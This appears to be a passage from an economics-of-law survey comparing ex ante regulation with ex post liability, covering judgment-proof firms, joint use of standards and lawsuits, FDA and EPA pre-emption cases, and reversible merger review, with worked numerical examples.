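Thirty years later, Galle took up the case for early control in *In Praise of Ex Ante Regulation*, arguing against what he saw as a developing consensus that incentives work best after the fact. Logue, one of the scholars Galle had in mind, replied that no such consensus existed. Economists tend to agree that putting a price on harm is better than telling firms which equipment to use, but they disagree about whether to collect the price before or after the harm. Much of Galle's case is for taxes in advance, which are less intrusive than permits because anyone who pays may go ahead.

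Galle's most familiar argument is about what he calls liquidity and others call the judgment-proof problem. Logue illustrates it with a widget that has a 1 in 100,000 chance of exploding and doing $10 million of harm. A company with at least $10 million treats the threat of liability as a cost of $100 per widget. A company with $2 million can lose no more than that, so it treats the threat as a cost of $20 per widget. If a $75 device would prevent the explosions, only the richer company would fit it.

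A tax of $100 on each widget avoids the problem because the company pays it out of sales, $100 at a time, rather than having to find $10 million. But the tax has to be lower for widgets fitted with the device. Otherwise the company will make fewer widgets but have no reason to make them safer. An order to fit the device also works if the penalty for disobeying is more than $75 and the company can afford to pay it.

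Galle thinks the problem is worst in limited-liability firms, whose owners can lose what they have invested but not their other property. A low y sometimes results from bad luck or small size, but these owners can also lower it deliberately. They can pay out profits as they arrive, or put a dangerous activity in a separate company with few assets, leaving little to collect if a court later rules against the company.

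Logue accepts nearly all of this and again proposes compulsory liability insurance. Where the premium would drive out an activity society wants, he suggests that the government subsidise the premium but keep it higher for dangerous firms than for safe ones, so that taking care still saves money.

Galle's doubts about insurers rest mainly on a comparison with banks. Lenders also lose money when a huge judgment bankrupts a borrower, yet they do little to make borrowers avoid such judgments. Logue finds the comparison weak because liability claims are a liability insurer's whole business. For a lender, a lawsuit against a borrower is "a fairly small dot on the radar screen", since a loan can also go bad because of a recession, a failed product or poor management.

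Logue has the better argument about motives, because insurers have a stronger reason than banks to watch their customers. But the reply doesn't show that insurers watch closely enough to replace a regulator. Compulsory insurance is also a form of control in advance, so the two writers disagree mostly over whether an official or an insurer should set the price that a judgment-proof firm pays.

### Managers who will have left

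A rich company can still ignore a future lawsuit, because the managers who decide how much to spend on safety may expect to be gone by the time a court rules. Suppose a danger takes ten years to surface and a manager sees a one in five chance of still being there. If he cares only about costs that arrive while he is there, he counts an expected liability of $100 per widget as $20. A rich company run by this manager would behave like Logue's poor company. In Shavell's formula, the manager's chance of still being there multiplies q.

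Multiplying the damages could offset this if the company were rich enough to pay five times the harm. But a larger award does not deter a manager who is certain to leave before it is due.

Logue calls this "a serious limitation" on control after the fact, and agrees that even a short-sighted executive would find it hard to ignore a tax or an order that takes effect now. Logue again proposes insurance, because the premium is due while the executive is still in office. Such an executive has little reason to buy insurance voluntarily, so Logue would make it compulsory here too.

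Another approach is to threaten the manager instead of the company. One of Galle's examples was the risk that banks pose to the wider financial system. Logue and co-authors (2026) propose a civil penalty that would recover pay from bank executives whose negligence substantially increased the risk of their bank's collapse. They present the penalty as a supplement to new banking rules, not a replacement.

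Such a penalty can reach executives after they leave, unlike damages against the bank. But it encourages care only up to the value of what it can take, and a banker's pay is small compared with the cost of a failed bank. The judgment-proof problem therefore applies to individual bankers too. The penalty may still be quite effective because it depends on negligence. A banker who can keep all their pay by taking reasonable care has a stronger incentive to be careful than one who pays a share of every loss, for the same reason that the negligence rule did well in Shavell's example.

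### Penalties that never arrive

Firms can also lobby to cancel a penalty before they have to pay it. A government may sincerely announce that it will punish whoever causes a disaster, then find ten years later that the culprit is a large employer with allies in the legislature. If firms foresee this, the announcement does not deter them. Economists call this problem time inconsistency, meaning that the policy that was best to announce is no longer the one the government wants to carry out.

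Logue answers that the payment should be automatic. Under workers' compensation or the federal scheme for vaccine injuries, a victim who shows a covered injury receives money without a new vote. These schemes also create a group with a reason to defend them. Tort law, the law under which injured people sue, has survived many years of lobbying by the companies that pay for it, and Logue takes this as a sign that the problem is manageable.

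The survival of tort law is weaker evidence than it looks, because legislatures can limit lawsuits without abolishing them, for instance by capping damages. Firms can also lobby against more than after-the-fact penalties. They can press for a lower tax or an easier permit, and they can do so every year. Galle's point is strongest for one-off penalties on a few large firms, where a politician can see exactly whom the decision will hurt.

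### One price or several

The best argument for liability was that an authority acting beforehand must treat different people alike. Galle's most original contribution is to ask how much the authority would have to know to treat them differently. In Logue's version, a regulator that knows only the average danger of widgets charges every maker the same tax, so makers of safe widgets pay too much and makers of dangerous ones too little. Each maker also has a reason to spend less on safety, because the added danger is averaged across all makers. If the regulator kept updating the tax to match the average, the market for safe widgets could gradually disappear.

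But the regulator may be able to sort the makers into a few groups, such as very safe, moderately safe and borderline unsafe, and charge each group its own average. In Galle's mathematical simulations of this kind of sorting, using three prices instead of one cut the loss from charging people the wrong amount by about three quarters.

Shavell's example gives a similar answer for standards. Suppose the regulator can tell whether a person might do $10,000 to $39,000, $40,000 to $69,000, or $70,000 to $100,000 of harm, and sets the best standard for each band. The average cost falls from $96.13 to $94.91, which removes about four-fifths of the waste from a single standard. Three standards would beat strict liability in all but the first of Shavell's three cases. So private knowledge can give liability a large advantage over a regulator who knows nothing about individuals, but that advantage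 can be small once the regulator knows a little.

The result depends on putting people in the right group. Logue warns that if dangerous firms can pass as safe ones, several prices may be worse than one. In the same example, if everybody gets into the lowest band, the required spending on care drops to $78.04 and the average cost rises to $100.49, more than $4 above the cost of the single standard. This is a practical danger because applicants know what the bands are and have a reason to misdescribe themselves.

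Simkovic (2018) proposes that the government charge firms for limited liability, at first at similar rates for everyone. Firms with little chance of doing more harm than they could pay for would give it up to save the fee, while riskier firms would keep it and pay. Regulators could then concentrate on the industries whose firms had paid. The scheme uses what firms privately know about their own risks without waiting for an accident, although a safe firm might also pay if its investors dislike risk.

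Galle also argues that courts divide cases too finely. A trial is an expensive attempt to determine the exact harm that one defendant did to one victim, and Galle suspects that systems built this way are "wastefully over-investing in precision". The authority is also more likely to put someone in the wrong category when there are more categories.

Logue replies that Galle overlooks a second use for an exact measure of a victim's loss, which is to set the victim's compensation. People who dislike risk value that compensation, so the expense of measuring the loss is not all wasted. Logue adds that insurers have long done the sorting Galle recommends. They put customers with similar risks in a pool, charge everyone in it about the same premium, and stop refining the pools when another distinction would cost more than it brought in.

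Logue nevertheless agrees that American courts probably spend too much on accuracy. Workers' compensation and the vaccine scheme pay fixed amounts for broad categories of injury, and he would consider something similar for accidents involving self-driving cars. Such schemes reduce the expense of precision but still pay only after the harm, and they don't help a victim who cannot show where the injury came from.

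Under the taxes that Galle favours, by contrast, nobody has to trace a particular illness to a particular chimney, because the factory has already paid for its smoke. But the authority must predict the harm to set the tax, and such taxes are uncommon. Shavell observes in *Corrective Taxation versus Liability* that oil spills, crane mishaps and car collisions are all subject to liability but not to taxation. It is much harder to tax a crane operator for a small chance of causing an accident next year than to meter a chimney and tax its smoke, so the practical way to control a crane's risk in advance is a rule about how to use it.

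## The case for using both, and whether approval should protect from lawsuits

American law controls many risky activities both by regulating them in advance and by imposing liability for harm afterwards. An injured passer-by can sue a crane operator, for example, even though rules govern how the crane is used. Kolstad, Johnson and Ulen (1987), in *Ex Post Liability for Harm vs. Ex Ante Safety Regulation*, give the example of a noisy, dusty cement works beside a hospital. Zoning rules exist to keep the two apart, and the owner of the works is also liable for the nuisance. Federal law likewise regulates how firms dispose of toxic waste and makes them liable for the harm it does. Economists, however, had usually treated the two methods as substitutes and recommended whichever was cheaper to run.

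### A low minimum with liability above it

In Shavell's model with ninety-one kinds of injurer, a regulator can set a minimum standard of care and also leave injurers liable. Each injurer then spends the required minimum on care or the amount that the threat of a lawsuit makes worthwhile, whichever is higher.

A standard that works alone has to suit everyone, including people who could do $100,000 of harm, so the best one is high, at $86.12. With liability in place, the standard affects only people who would otherwise spend less than it requires. If the threat of suit is fairly strong, these are people who could do little harm, and a lower standard suits them better. The best standard is still the level of care that is ideal for the average harm, but the average now covers only the people whom the standard affects. Liability takes up some of the slack, in Shavell's phrase, by leading people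 who could do more harm to spend at least as much as the standard requires.

| Assets and probability of suit | Best minimum alongside liability | Whom the minimum affects | Cost with both | Cost with liability alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $80,000 and 90% | $70 | People who could do less than about $13,000 of harm | $94.73 | $94.73 |
| $70,000 and 65% | $76 | People who could do less than about $31,000 of harm | $96.04 | $96.17 |
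| $60,000 and 50% | $86.12 | Everyone | $96.13 | $99.44 |

*Costs are the average cost of care and expected harm per person. The $86.12 standard alone costs $96.13.*

In the last case, adding liability changes nobody's behaviour. Fear of a lawsuit alone would lead even the most dangerous people to spend only about $80 on care, so lowering the standard to just below $86.12 would reduce everybody's care. The regulator therefore does best to keep the standard at $86.12.

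The gains in the other two cases are tiny. Adding the $70 minimum to liability saves about a tenth of a cent per person. The $76 minimum saves 13 cents, which is less than almost any inspection would cost. Shavell proves that using both is best whenever the threat of suit is weakened but not too weak. The proof leaves out the cost of inspectors, which could easily reverse the result in this example.

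Setting the minimum too high is a more expensive mistake. If the regulator in the first case kept the $86.12 standard and added liability, the average cost would be $95.80, over a dollar more than with liability alone. Nearly half of the people would spend more on care than their own risk justified.

A minimum is more useful when the regulator knows about a danger that other people underestimate. In the version of the model where only the regulator knows the size of part of the harm, people expect that part to be $10,000. If that part is actually $20,000, the best minimum in the first case rises from $70 to $81, and adding it to liability saves about 40 cents per person. If that part is zero, people already take more than enough care, so the best minimum is zero.

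Differences in wealth also strengthen the case for using both. Schmitz, in *On the Joint Use of Liability and Safety Regulation*, objects that earlier models rely on persistent errors in enforcement, and shows that joint use can be worthwhile even without such errors if some injurers are richer than others. To illustrate this with Shavell's example, suppose everyone who does harm faces a lawsuit, but half the people can pay in full and the other half own nothing that a court could take. Liability gives the second half no reason to take care. A standard of $86.12 makes them take care, but it also makes some of the rich overspend. When liability is used as well, the best minimum standard is about $84.60 and the average cost is $95.84, which is 29 cents less than with the standard alone.

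### Not knowing what a court will demand

These arguments assume that some injurers avoid being sued, cannot pay or misjudge the danger. Kolstad and colleagues give another reason to use both, which applies even to a rich firm that is certain to be sued. Under a negligence rule, the firm has to choose its level of care before it knows what level a court will require.

Let C(x) be the cost of taking care x, A(x) the expected cost of accidents at that level, and R(x) the chance that a court would find x too little. The firm minimises

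C(x) + A(x)R(x)

If the firm knew that courts would require exactly the ideal level x\*, R would fall from one to zero at that point and the firm would choose x\*, as the homeowner did with the ropes. When the firm is unsure what courts will require, R falls gradually, and extra care reduces its expected bill in two ways.

More care makes accidents rarer or less severe, which the paper calls the injury effect. The firm gains only part of this benefit, because in some of those accidents a court would have cleared it anyway. More care also raises the chance that a court will clear the firm if an accident does happen. This is the liability effect, and it can be large, because a firm that just meets the court's standard pays nothing. If f(x) is the rate at which R falls as care rises, the firm stops adding care when

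C′(x) = −A′(x)R(x) + A(x)f(x)

The injury effect is the first term on the right and the liability effect is the second. At the ideal level of care, spending another dollar on care saves society exactly one dollar, but it may save the firm more or less than that.

On Shavell's curve, ideal care for a firm that could do $55,000 of harm costs $86.12 and leaves $10 of expected harm. Suppose the firm thinks the court's standard is equally likely to be anywhere within $20 of the ideal. If it spends $86.12, its chance of being found negligent after an accident is one half, so another dollar of care saves it 50 cents through the injury effect. That dollar also cuts the chance of a negligence finding by 2.5 percentage points, which saves another 25 cents. The total saving of 75 cents is less than the dollar spent, so the firm spends about $2.18 less than the ideal.

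If the court's standard is certain to be within $5 of the ideal, the injury effect is still worth 50 cents, but the liability effect is worth a dollar. The firm spends about $2.35 too much because a little extra care makes it much less likely to be held liable. If the standard could be up to $10 above or below the ideal, the two effects add up to exactly a dollar and the firm chooses the ideal level.

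People therefore take too little care when uncertainty is great and too much when it is slight. Kolstad and colleagues thought uncertainty would be great for genetic engineering, then a new technology with no settled precedents, and slight for car accidents. Firms also take too little care if the last bit of precaution is very expensive, or if they believe courts will be far too lenient.

### Why the minimum should be below the ideal

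A regulatory minimum can correct the shortfall by changing what the firm expects from courts. Kolstad and colleagues assume that the firm rules out any legal standard below the regulator's minimum and doesn't otherwise change its beliefs. In the example with the $20 range, a minimum of $76.12 removes the most lenient quarter of the possible standards. A firm spending $86.12 would then have a two in three chance of being found negligent after an accident, and another dollar of care would cut that chance by one thirtieth. The two effects are worth 67 cents and 33 cents, which add up to the extra dollar spent, so the firm spends $86.12.

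A minimum of $86.12 would be too high. The firm would still worry about courts that wanted more, and would spend about $3 above the ideal to protect itself. In general, the best minimum s\* satisfies

C′(x\*)[R(s\*) − R(x\*)] = A(x\*)f(x\*)

The right-hand side is positive as long as the court's standard might be close to the ideal. R(s\*) is then greater than R(x\*), and since R falls as care rises, the minimum s\* must be below the ideal x\*. The minimum should equal the ideal only if the liability effect is absent there, for instance because no lawsuit could succeed.

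In Shavell's model, a minimum affects only people who would otherwise fall below it, but here it also makes firms already above it more careful. That helps when a firm takes too little care, but does harm when it already takes too much.

The result depends heavily on the model's assumption that firms do not take a low minimum as a sign that courts will not expect much. American courts treat compliance with a safety rule as evidence of reasonable care, though not as proof of it, so a firm might read a low minimum that way and spend less on safety than before.

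Ewerhart and Schmitz (1998), in *Ex Post Liability for Harm vs. Ex Ante Safety Regulation*, found a smaller gap in the mathematics. The formula multiplies the average cost of accidents by the chance of being found negligent. But the same evidence could lead a court to demand more care and award higher damages, so a firm found negligent would pay more than the average. They repair the argument by assuming that damages equal the harm expected beforehand, and that the chance of an accident does not depend on the facts that shape the court's view. The example above meets both conditions.

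### The case against protection from lawsuits

In both models, people must remain liable after they have met the minimum. If compliance gave immunity, nobody in Shavell's example would spend more than the standard required. The average cost would rise from $94.73 to $120.15 with the $70 minimum, and from $96.04 to $103.52 with the $76 minimum. The regulator would have to go back to requiring $86.12 from everyone. Immunity therefore makes sense only with a standard strict enough to work without liability.

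Shavell's practical reason for keeping lawsuits is that regulators examine fewer aspects of conduct than courts do, so they miss dangers like the oily rags. A Florida law on barriers around home swimming pools, for instance, lists eight requirements. New York City's much longer fire code describes its contents as "reasonable minimum requirements". If meeting such a list protected an owner from suit, the owner could ignore every danger not on it. Shavell points out that with both regulation and lawsuits, even a restaurant with no money to lose has to put up exit signs, and owners with more to lose also have a reason to deal with the rags.

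This is a strong argument against immunity when officials never examined the precaution at issue. It is weaker when an agency has studied a particular danger and decided that no further precaution is needed. A jury that disagrees is overruling the agency and may be wrong to do so.

### When mistaken courts keep good products away

Schwartzstein and Shleifer (2009), in *An Activity-Generating Theory of Regulation*, argue that mistakes by courts can justify protecting firms from lawsuits. In their model, only some firms are dangerous enough to need a precaution. Courts can see whether a firm took the precaution, but they sometimes misjudge whether it was needed.

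Suppose the precaution costs $6 million. It cuts a dangerous firm's risk of an accident from 20 per cent to 5 per cent, but a safe firm's risk is 10 per cent with or without it. An accident does $48 million of harm, and courts misclassify a quarter of each kind of firm. A dangerous firm that skips the precaution has a 20 per cent chance of an accident and, after one, a 75 per cent chance of losing in court. Damages must therefore be at least $40 million to make it spend the $6 million.

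A safe firm rightly skips the precaution, but it has a 10 per cent chance of an accident and, if one happens, a 25 per cent chance of losing in court. With damages of $40 million, its expected liability is $1 million. If the firm would earn only $500,000, it will not launch the product, even if the product would bring society $10 million in benefits and only $4.8 million in expected harm.

The argument depends on this difference between what the firm earns and what society gains. The paper finds that strict liability alone gives the ideal result when firms capture the full benefit of their products. It also assumes that the government cannot make up the difference with a subsidy.

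A regulator can help by examining firms beforehand and reducing the liability of those it judges safe. If it never mistakes a dangerous firm for a safe one, firms judged safe should have complete immunity. If it sometimes does, some dangerous firms will get immunity and skip the precaution. In the example, each of these firms would bring $10 million of benefits and $9.6 million of expected harm, so society still gains slightly and complete immunity remains the better rule.

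If the benefits were only $9 million, each of these firms would do more harm than good. Damages should then be lower for firms judged safe, but not zero. Damages of $20 million would cost a safe firm $500,000 on average, which the least profitable safe firm could just afford. A dangerous firm would expect to pay $3 million and might stay out.

The regulator doesn't have to be very accurate for immunity to be worthwhile. If private earnings in the $10 million case are spread evenly from $500,000 to $10 million, immunity is worthwhile when at least half the firms judged safe are safe and fewer than half of the other firms are. Schwartzstein and Shleifer suggest that vaccines and other medical innovations might qualify for immunity, but aircraft maintenance would not.

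Their model does not cover dangers discovered after a product's launch, because the regulator in it judges the product only once, beforehand. It also does not count compensation as a benefit in its own right. Someone injured by a product protected from lawsuits gets no compensation unless a public scheme pays, as one does for vaccine injuries.

### Devices, drugs and weedkiller

American law has differed between medical devices and drugs on whether approval protects manufacturers from lawsuits, although the FDA approves both. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the US Supreme Court held by eight votes to one that a 1976 law protects the makers of devices with the FDA's premarket approval from many lawsuits under state law. The 1976 law bars states from adding to federal safety requirements for devices or setting different ones, a restriction called pre-emption. The Congressional Research Service's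 *Riegel v. Medtronic, Inc.* lists claims about design, testing, manufacture and labelling among those barred, to the extent that they would require something different from what the FDA approved.

Justice Antonin Scalia's majority opinion made an argument much like Schwartzstein and Shleifer's. In a passage that Legal Examiner quotes, he wrote that a jury "sees only the cost of a more dangerous design", because the patients who benefited from it are not in court. Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg, the lone dissenter, found it hard to believe that Congress had silently removed every legal remedy for people injured by defective devices. However, KFF Health News' *Supreme Court Rules FDA Approval of Certain Medical Devices Protects Manufacturers* explains that the ruling covers only devices that went through premarket approval, the FDA's most thorough review.

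A year later, in *Wyeth v. Levine*, the court ruled six to three against similar protection for the drug company Wyeth. A Vermont woman had lost an arm after an injection of Wyeth's anti-nausea drug Phenergan, and argued that the label should have given a stronger warning. According to JURIST's *Supreme Court rules state law not preempted in drug labeling case* (2009), Wyeth replied that changing the label would have violated FDA requirements. But FDA rules let a drug company strengthen a warning in response to new safety information without waiting for approval, so Wyeth could have obeyed both federal and state law. Congress had also never written a pre-emption clause for prescription drugs, as it had for devices.

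In 2006, the FDA claimed that its approval of a label should override state law. In *Wyeth v. Levine*, the US Supreme Court gave this view no weight, partly because the agency had long treated state law as "a complementary form of drug regulation" and did not explain why it had changed its position. In a separate opinion, Breyer (2009) added that lawsuits sometimes help the FDA "uncover unknown drug hazards".

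The theory of mistaken courts cannot explain this split, since a new drug can benefit patients as much as a new device. But the legal difference has some economic logic. In Shavell's model, liability is useful because it makes people do more than the minimum. A drug company can respond to the threat of a lawsuit by adding a warning on its own, but the maker of an approved device needs the FDA's permission to change the device or its label. The approved version is therefore a maximum as well as a minimum, though the threat of a lawsuit can still make the maker ask for permission or stop selling the device.

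The US Supreme Court applied the same reasoning to pesticides in *Monsanto Co. v. Durnell* (2026). John Durnell had used the weedkiller Roundup for about twenty years and developed non-Hodgkin's lymphoma, a cancer. A Missouri jury awarded him $1.25 million because the label did not warn of cancer. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had repeatedly concluded that glyphosate, the active ingredient, was unlikely to cause cancer, and Monsanto could not add a cancer warning without the agency's approval. The justices held by seven votes to two that federal law barred the claim, and called *Riegel* "dispositive".

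The decision is partly consistent with Shavell's point about what regulators examine, because it gave immunity only on a question the agency had considered. In an earlier case, the court had allowed claims that a pesticide did not work as its label promised, since the EPA did not check effectiveness when it approved labels. The EPA does check safety, so in the later case the court barred a claim that the label needed another safety warning.

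An agency's decision can still go out of date. Durnell raised this problem, and the majority replied that manufacturers must report new evidence of harm or face penalties, that anyone can petition the EPA to act, and that the agency can demand a new label at any time. The agency must also formally review each pesticide every fifteen years. In dissent, Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson, joined by Justice Neil Gorsuch, thought that the requirement that mattered was the continuing federal ban on misleading or inadequate labels, and that approval does not permanently settle whether a label complies. According to a summary of the dissent by IRMI, a publisher on risk and insurance, the ruling may give manufacturers less reason to seek a stronger label when new risks emerge. The prospect of paying every user who falls ill gives a manufacturer a stronger reason to look for new evidence than the duty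 to report, which covers evidence it already has.

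## The case for a reversible trial: allow, watch and undo

The arguments so far assume that somebody, either the injurer or an official, can judge a risk beforehand, but for some activities nobody can. When Facebook bought the messaging service WhatsApp in 2014, no one could observe how the combined company would affect competition, because it did not exist yet. Ottaviani and Wickelgren give other examples, such as drilling for oil in the Alaskan wilderness, releasing a genetically modified organism, and selling a loan that suits sophisticated borrowers but misleads others. An official can learn whether such an activity is harmful only by allowing it, and can then stop it if stopping is not too expensive.

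### What a trial is worth

In Ottaviani and Wickelgren's model, a regulator first decides whether to allow an activity. If the activity goes ahead, its first-period effect on society is θ, which may be good or bad and includes the firm's profit. Everyone then learns θ. The regulator can let the activity continue, which adds nθ, or undo it at cost k. The longer the activity lasts, the larger n is. Undoing the activity does not reverse its first-period effect, so it is closer to withdrawal than to rollback.

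Once θ is known, the regulator should undo the activity if the harm still to come is greater than the undo cost, or θ < −k/n. A mildly harmful activity should stay, even though the regulator would have done better to block it at the start. The value of allowing the activity and then reviewing it is therefore

E(θ) + E[max(nθ, −k)]

Suppose that θ is either +10 or −14 with equal chances, and that n is 4. The average effect is −2 per period, so allowing the activity permanently would lose 10 on average, and a regulator that could not reverse its decision should refuse. With a review after the first period, a good activity yields 10 + 40 = 50, while a bad one loses 14 plus the undo cost, k. The average is 18 − 0.5k, so the regulator should allow the activity unless k is more than 36.

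If k is between 36 and 56, the regulator should block the activity but still undo it if somebody has already allowed it and it has turned out badly. If k is above 56, undoing the activity costs more than the harm it would prevent, so the review is useless.

A trial also changes how confident an official needs to be of a good outcome. With a gain G of 10 and a loss L of 14 per period, the threshold for a final decision, L/(G + L), is 58 per cent. If the official can undo a bad result, it falls to

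(L + k)/[(1 + n)G + L + k]

With an undo cost of 10, a trial is worthwhile if the activity has more than a 32 per cent chance of being beneficial. An activity that is twice as likely to be harmful as beneficial is therefore still worth trying.

Ottaviani and Wickelgren prove that a regulator should tolerate a higher undo cost when the activity will last longer or its prospects are better. It should also do so when the effects are more uncertain. If θ in the example were +20 or −24, the average would still be −2, but the trial would be worthwhile up to an undo cost of 76 instead of 36. This is because the regulator would keep the larger gain for both periods and suffer the larger loss for only one.

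This last result contradicts the usual instinct to be more careful when less is known. It assumes that only average losses matter, as Shavell's model does, and that the cost of undoing is the same for every outcome, although only the cost of undoing a bad outcome matters in the example. An organism that spreads aggressively may be both more harmful than expected and harder to remove. If it cannot be removed at all, the regulator cannot limit the loss to one period, and greater uncertainty is no longer a reason to go ahead.

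An older theory of irreversible decisions, which Kenneth Arrow, Anthony Fisher and Claude Henry developed in 1974, supports waiting. In that theory, information arrives whether or not anyone acts, so people can learn while keeping the choice open. In Ottaviani and Wickelgren's model, by contrast, people learn nothing by waiting. The case for a trial is therefore weaker wherever tests, experience abroad or ordinary research would answer the question without one.

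### Harm that goes unnoticed, and studies done first

The model also assumes that the effect always becomes known after one period. To relax this in the illustration, let d be the chance that someone notices the harm if the activity is bad. Unnoticed harm continues and causes a total loss of 70. With an undo cost of 10, noticing the harm limits the loss to 24. The value of the trial is then −10 + 23d, which is positive only if d is more than about 0.43.

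| Undo cost, k | Value of the trial if harm is always noticed | Chance of noticing harm needed to justify the trial |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 18 | 36% |
| 10 | 13 | 43% |
| 20 | 8 | 56% |
| 30 | 3 | 77% |
| 36 | 0 | 100% |

A trial is a bad idea when harm is likely to stay hidden, even if undoing is free. An illness that surfaces after thirty years therefore counts against a trial, as it does against liability. But d is often higher than q, the probability of suit, because a victim has to prove who caused a particular illness, whereas a regulator only has to find that the illness is more common among people who took a drug. Withdrawal also works against a firm with no money, as long as somebody can pay the undo cost.

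The alternative to a trial is to study the activity first. Suppose a perfect study takes up the whole first period and costs c. The activity then goes ahead only if it is good, and only in the later period, so studying first yields 20 − c. Acting first yields 18 − 0.5k, which is better if c is more than 2 + 0.5k. The study avoids an average first-period loss of 2 and a one in two chance of paying the undo cost, k. If k is 10, studying first is better when c is less than 7.

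Imperfect monitoring makes studies more attractive. If someone notices harm only six times in ten, acting first yields 3.8, and a study is better if it costs less than 16.2. Better prospects make studies less attractive. If θ were +14 or −10, the first period would be worth 2 on average, and even a free study would be a mistake if undoing the action cost less than 4. But few real studies are perfect. Ottaviani and Wickelgren note that a drug's longer-term safety remains uncertain after clinical trials until many people have used it.

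### Good projects that never start

So far we have assumed that the firm goes ahead whenever the regulator allows it to. But a firm that expects a review may decide the project is not worth the risk, especially if it has to pay the undo cost itself. This is the chilling effect again, this time without any mistake by a court or regulator.

Ottaviani and Wickelgren give a numerical example, restated here in millions of dollars. A project's yearly effect on society is equally likely to be anything from −$50 million to +$100 million. It would run for one year before the review and two years after it, and undoing it would cost the firm $50 million. Suppose the firm's yearly profit is $10 million minus a quarter of the effect on society, so it earns most when the project does most harm. A merger can work this way, because greater power to raise prices increases both the merged company's profit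 and the harm it does.

The average effect is +$25 million a year. Without a review, society expects to gain $75 million over the three years, and the firm expects to earn about $11 million. With a review, there is a one in six chance that the effect would be worse than −$25 million and the regulator would undo the project. The firm would then lose its most profitable cases and pay the undo cost. Because it would expect to lose about $3.5 million overall, it never starts the project.

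If the firm went ahead under review, society's expected gain would be $79 million. The review adds about $4 million to that gain if the firm still goes ahead, but costs society $75 million if it deters the firm. A regulator in this position should promise not to carry out a review.

This happens only when the firm expects to gain less than society from the projects that the regulator leaves in place. A firm that keeps most of the benefit of a good project has much less reason to fear a review. The chilling effect is stronger if the regulator cares only about consumers, as most competition authorities do. Such a regulator ignores the firm's cost of undoing a project and reverses any project that harms consumers.

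In theory, two remedies are better than giving up the review. The government could pay about $21 million towards the undo cost whenever it reversed a project, which would be just enough to persuade the firm to start. Or the regulator could promise to be lenient and reverse the project only if its effect were worse than about −$31 million. The firm would then break even, and society would still expect to gain nearly $79 million. But Ottaviani and Wickelgren doubt that a regulator could make this promise credible. Outsiders can easily see whether a regulator has reversed an approved project, but not whether it has applied the standard it announced.

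### How firms respond to the threat of reversal

A firm that goes ahead may behave better because it knows a review is coming. Suppose a merger's benefit depends on how much it cuts costs, which only the merged company can observe. A company with large savings can afford to charge low prices, so the regulator can treat low prices as evidence that the merger should stand. Companies with moderate savings then charge less than they would like to pass the review. Ottaviani and Wickelgren call this the discipline effect, and suggest that Facebook's limits on forwarding WhatsApp messages, introduced to reduce misinformation, may also have been meant to win policymakers' goodwill.

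In the model, the firm behaves well only until the review, then raises its prices again. Its good behaviour also depends on the firm earning more when the activity is better for society. If harmful activities are the most profitable, the firms doing the most harm have the strongest reason to behave well before the review, and the regulator learns nothing from their good behaviour.

A firm can also protect itself by making the activity harder to undo. In the earlier illustration, the trial was worth 13 with an undo cost of 10. If the firm can raise that cost to 60 once it has permission, the regulator will leave even a bad activity in place, because undoing it would cost more than the 56 of harm still to come. The value of allowing the activity then falls to −10, so a regulator that foresees this should refuse at the start.

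Firms have a reason to keep the undo cost down, because they pay more if the regulator reverses the activity anyway. But Ottaviani and Wickelgren prove that the firm chooses a higher undo cost than is best for society. The regulator could threaten to reverse any activity whose undo cost the firm had inflated, but it would have to be able to specify in advance how high the cost should be.

Their main example is Facebook. When the European Commission approved Facebook's purchase of WhatsApp, it thought that connecting the two services would be technically difficult. In January 2019, Mark Zuckerberg announced that the company would integrate the systems behind WhatsApp, Instagram and Facebook Messenger. According to Axios' *The FTC's preemptive strike on Facebook* (2019), the company gave engineering and business reasons, while critics thought the integration would obstruct any later break-up.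 The news site PYMNTS reported that Joseph Simons, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, said a sale would be much easier while the businesses were separate than once "all the eggs are scrambled". The commission considered asking a court to stop the integration, and in December 2020 it sued to undo the purchases of WhatsApp and Instagram.

The FTC lost in November 2025, when the judge ruled that it had failed to prove an illegal monopoly, as Bloomberg Government's *Meta Wins FTC Antitrust Trial Over Instagram, WhatsApp Deals (4)* (2025) explains. The company, by then named Meta, was competing with YouTube and TikTok. The FTC has appealed, arguing in part that it only had to prove that Meta had a monopoly when it sued, according to MediaPost's *FTC Petitions Appeals Court To Revive Monopoly Charge Against Meta*.

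The case is weak evidence that firms defeat later review by raising the undo cost. Facebook may have had good technical reasons to integrate, and the FTC lost because of the state of competition, not because a break-up would be difficult. The delay is more telling, because in the model everyone knows the effect after one period, while here the parties were still arguing about it more than a decade after the purchases. If there was a monopoly in 2020, the review came too late to do anything about it.

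Reversals of approved mergers are generally rare, but that alone does not show that later review is useless. Deterring doubtful projects, improving firms' behaviour and raising the undo cost would all make reversals rarer, but only improving behaviour is good for society. Ottaviani and Wickelgren also cite John Kwoka and Tommaso Valletti's survey of past break-ups that led to lower prices and more innovation, which suggests that regulators may overestimate the undo cost.

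### When the evidence arrives gradually

Most evidence about a new product arrives gradually, from tests before launch and from customers afterwards. Henry and colleagues model this as a running estimate of the probability that the product is good. Improving the estimate costs money before launch. After launch, information is free, but a bad product does harm for as long as it is on sale.

The best policy sets three thresholds for the estimate. During testing, the developer should abandon the project if the estimate falls to the lowest threshold and launch the product if it rises to the highest. After launch, the product should leave the market for good if the estimate falls to the withdrawal threshold, which lies between the other two.

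A sensible regulator will leave some products on sale that it would not yet approve if they were new. It can require more tests of a new product without exposing the public, but its only alternative to leaving an existing product on sale, at least in the model, is to withdraw it permanently. The regulator should also tolerate an existing product that seems slightly more likely to do harm than good on balance, because further sales may show that it does more good.

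Firms would choose different thresholds. Suppose a good product brings society $10 million a year, of which the firm earns $4 million. A bad one costs society $5 million a year overall, but the firm still earns $4 million. Full liability would charge the firm for the $9 million that other people lose, leaving it with a loss of $5 million. The firm would then bear all of society's loss from a bad product but receive only 40 per cent of the gain from a good one, so it would abandon projects too early, launch too late and withdraw too soon.

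Liability of $6 million a year would correct the last of these errors. The firm would gain $4 million from a good product and lose $2 million on a bad one. Each is 40 per cent of society's gain or loss, so the firm would withdraw at the right moment. But it would still pay the full cost of testing, so it would test too little, abandoning some projects too early and launching others on too little evidence. Henry and colleagues show that when other people share in the benefits, no level of liability corrects every error, and the best level is always less than full compensation. It should be lower for projects that look unpromising at first, to encourage testing, and higher for promising ones, to discourage an early launch.

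The regulator could instead order the firm to withdraw a product at the same threshold. The product would leave the market on the same evidence, but the firm would keep its $4 million a year until then, even if the product was bad. This would make a launch worth more to the firm, so it would keep testing projects that it would have abandoned under liability.

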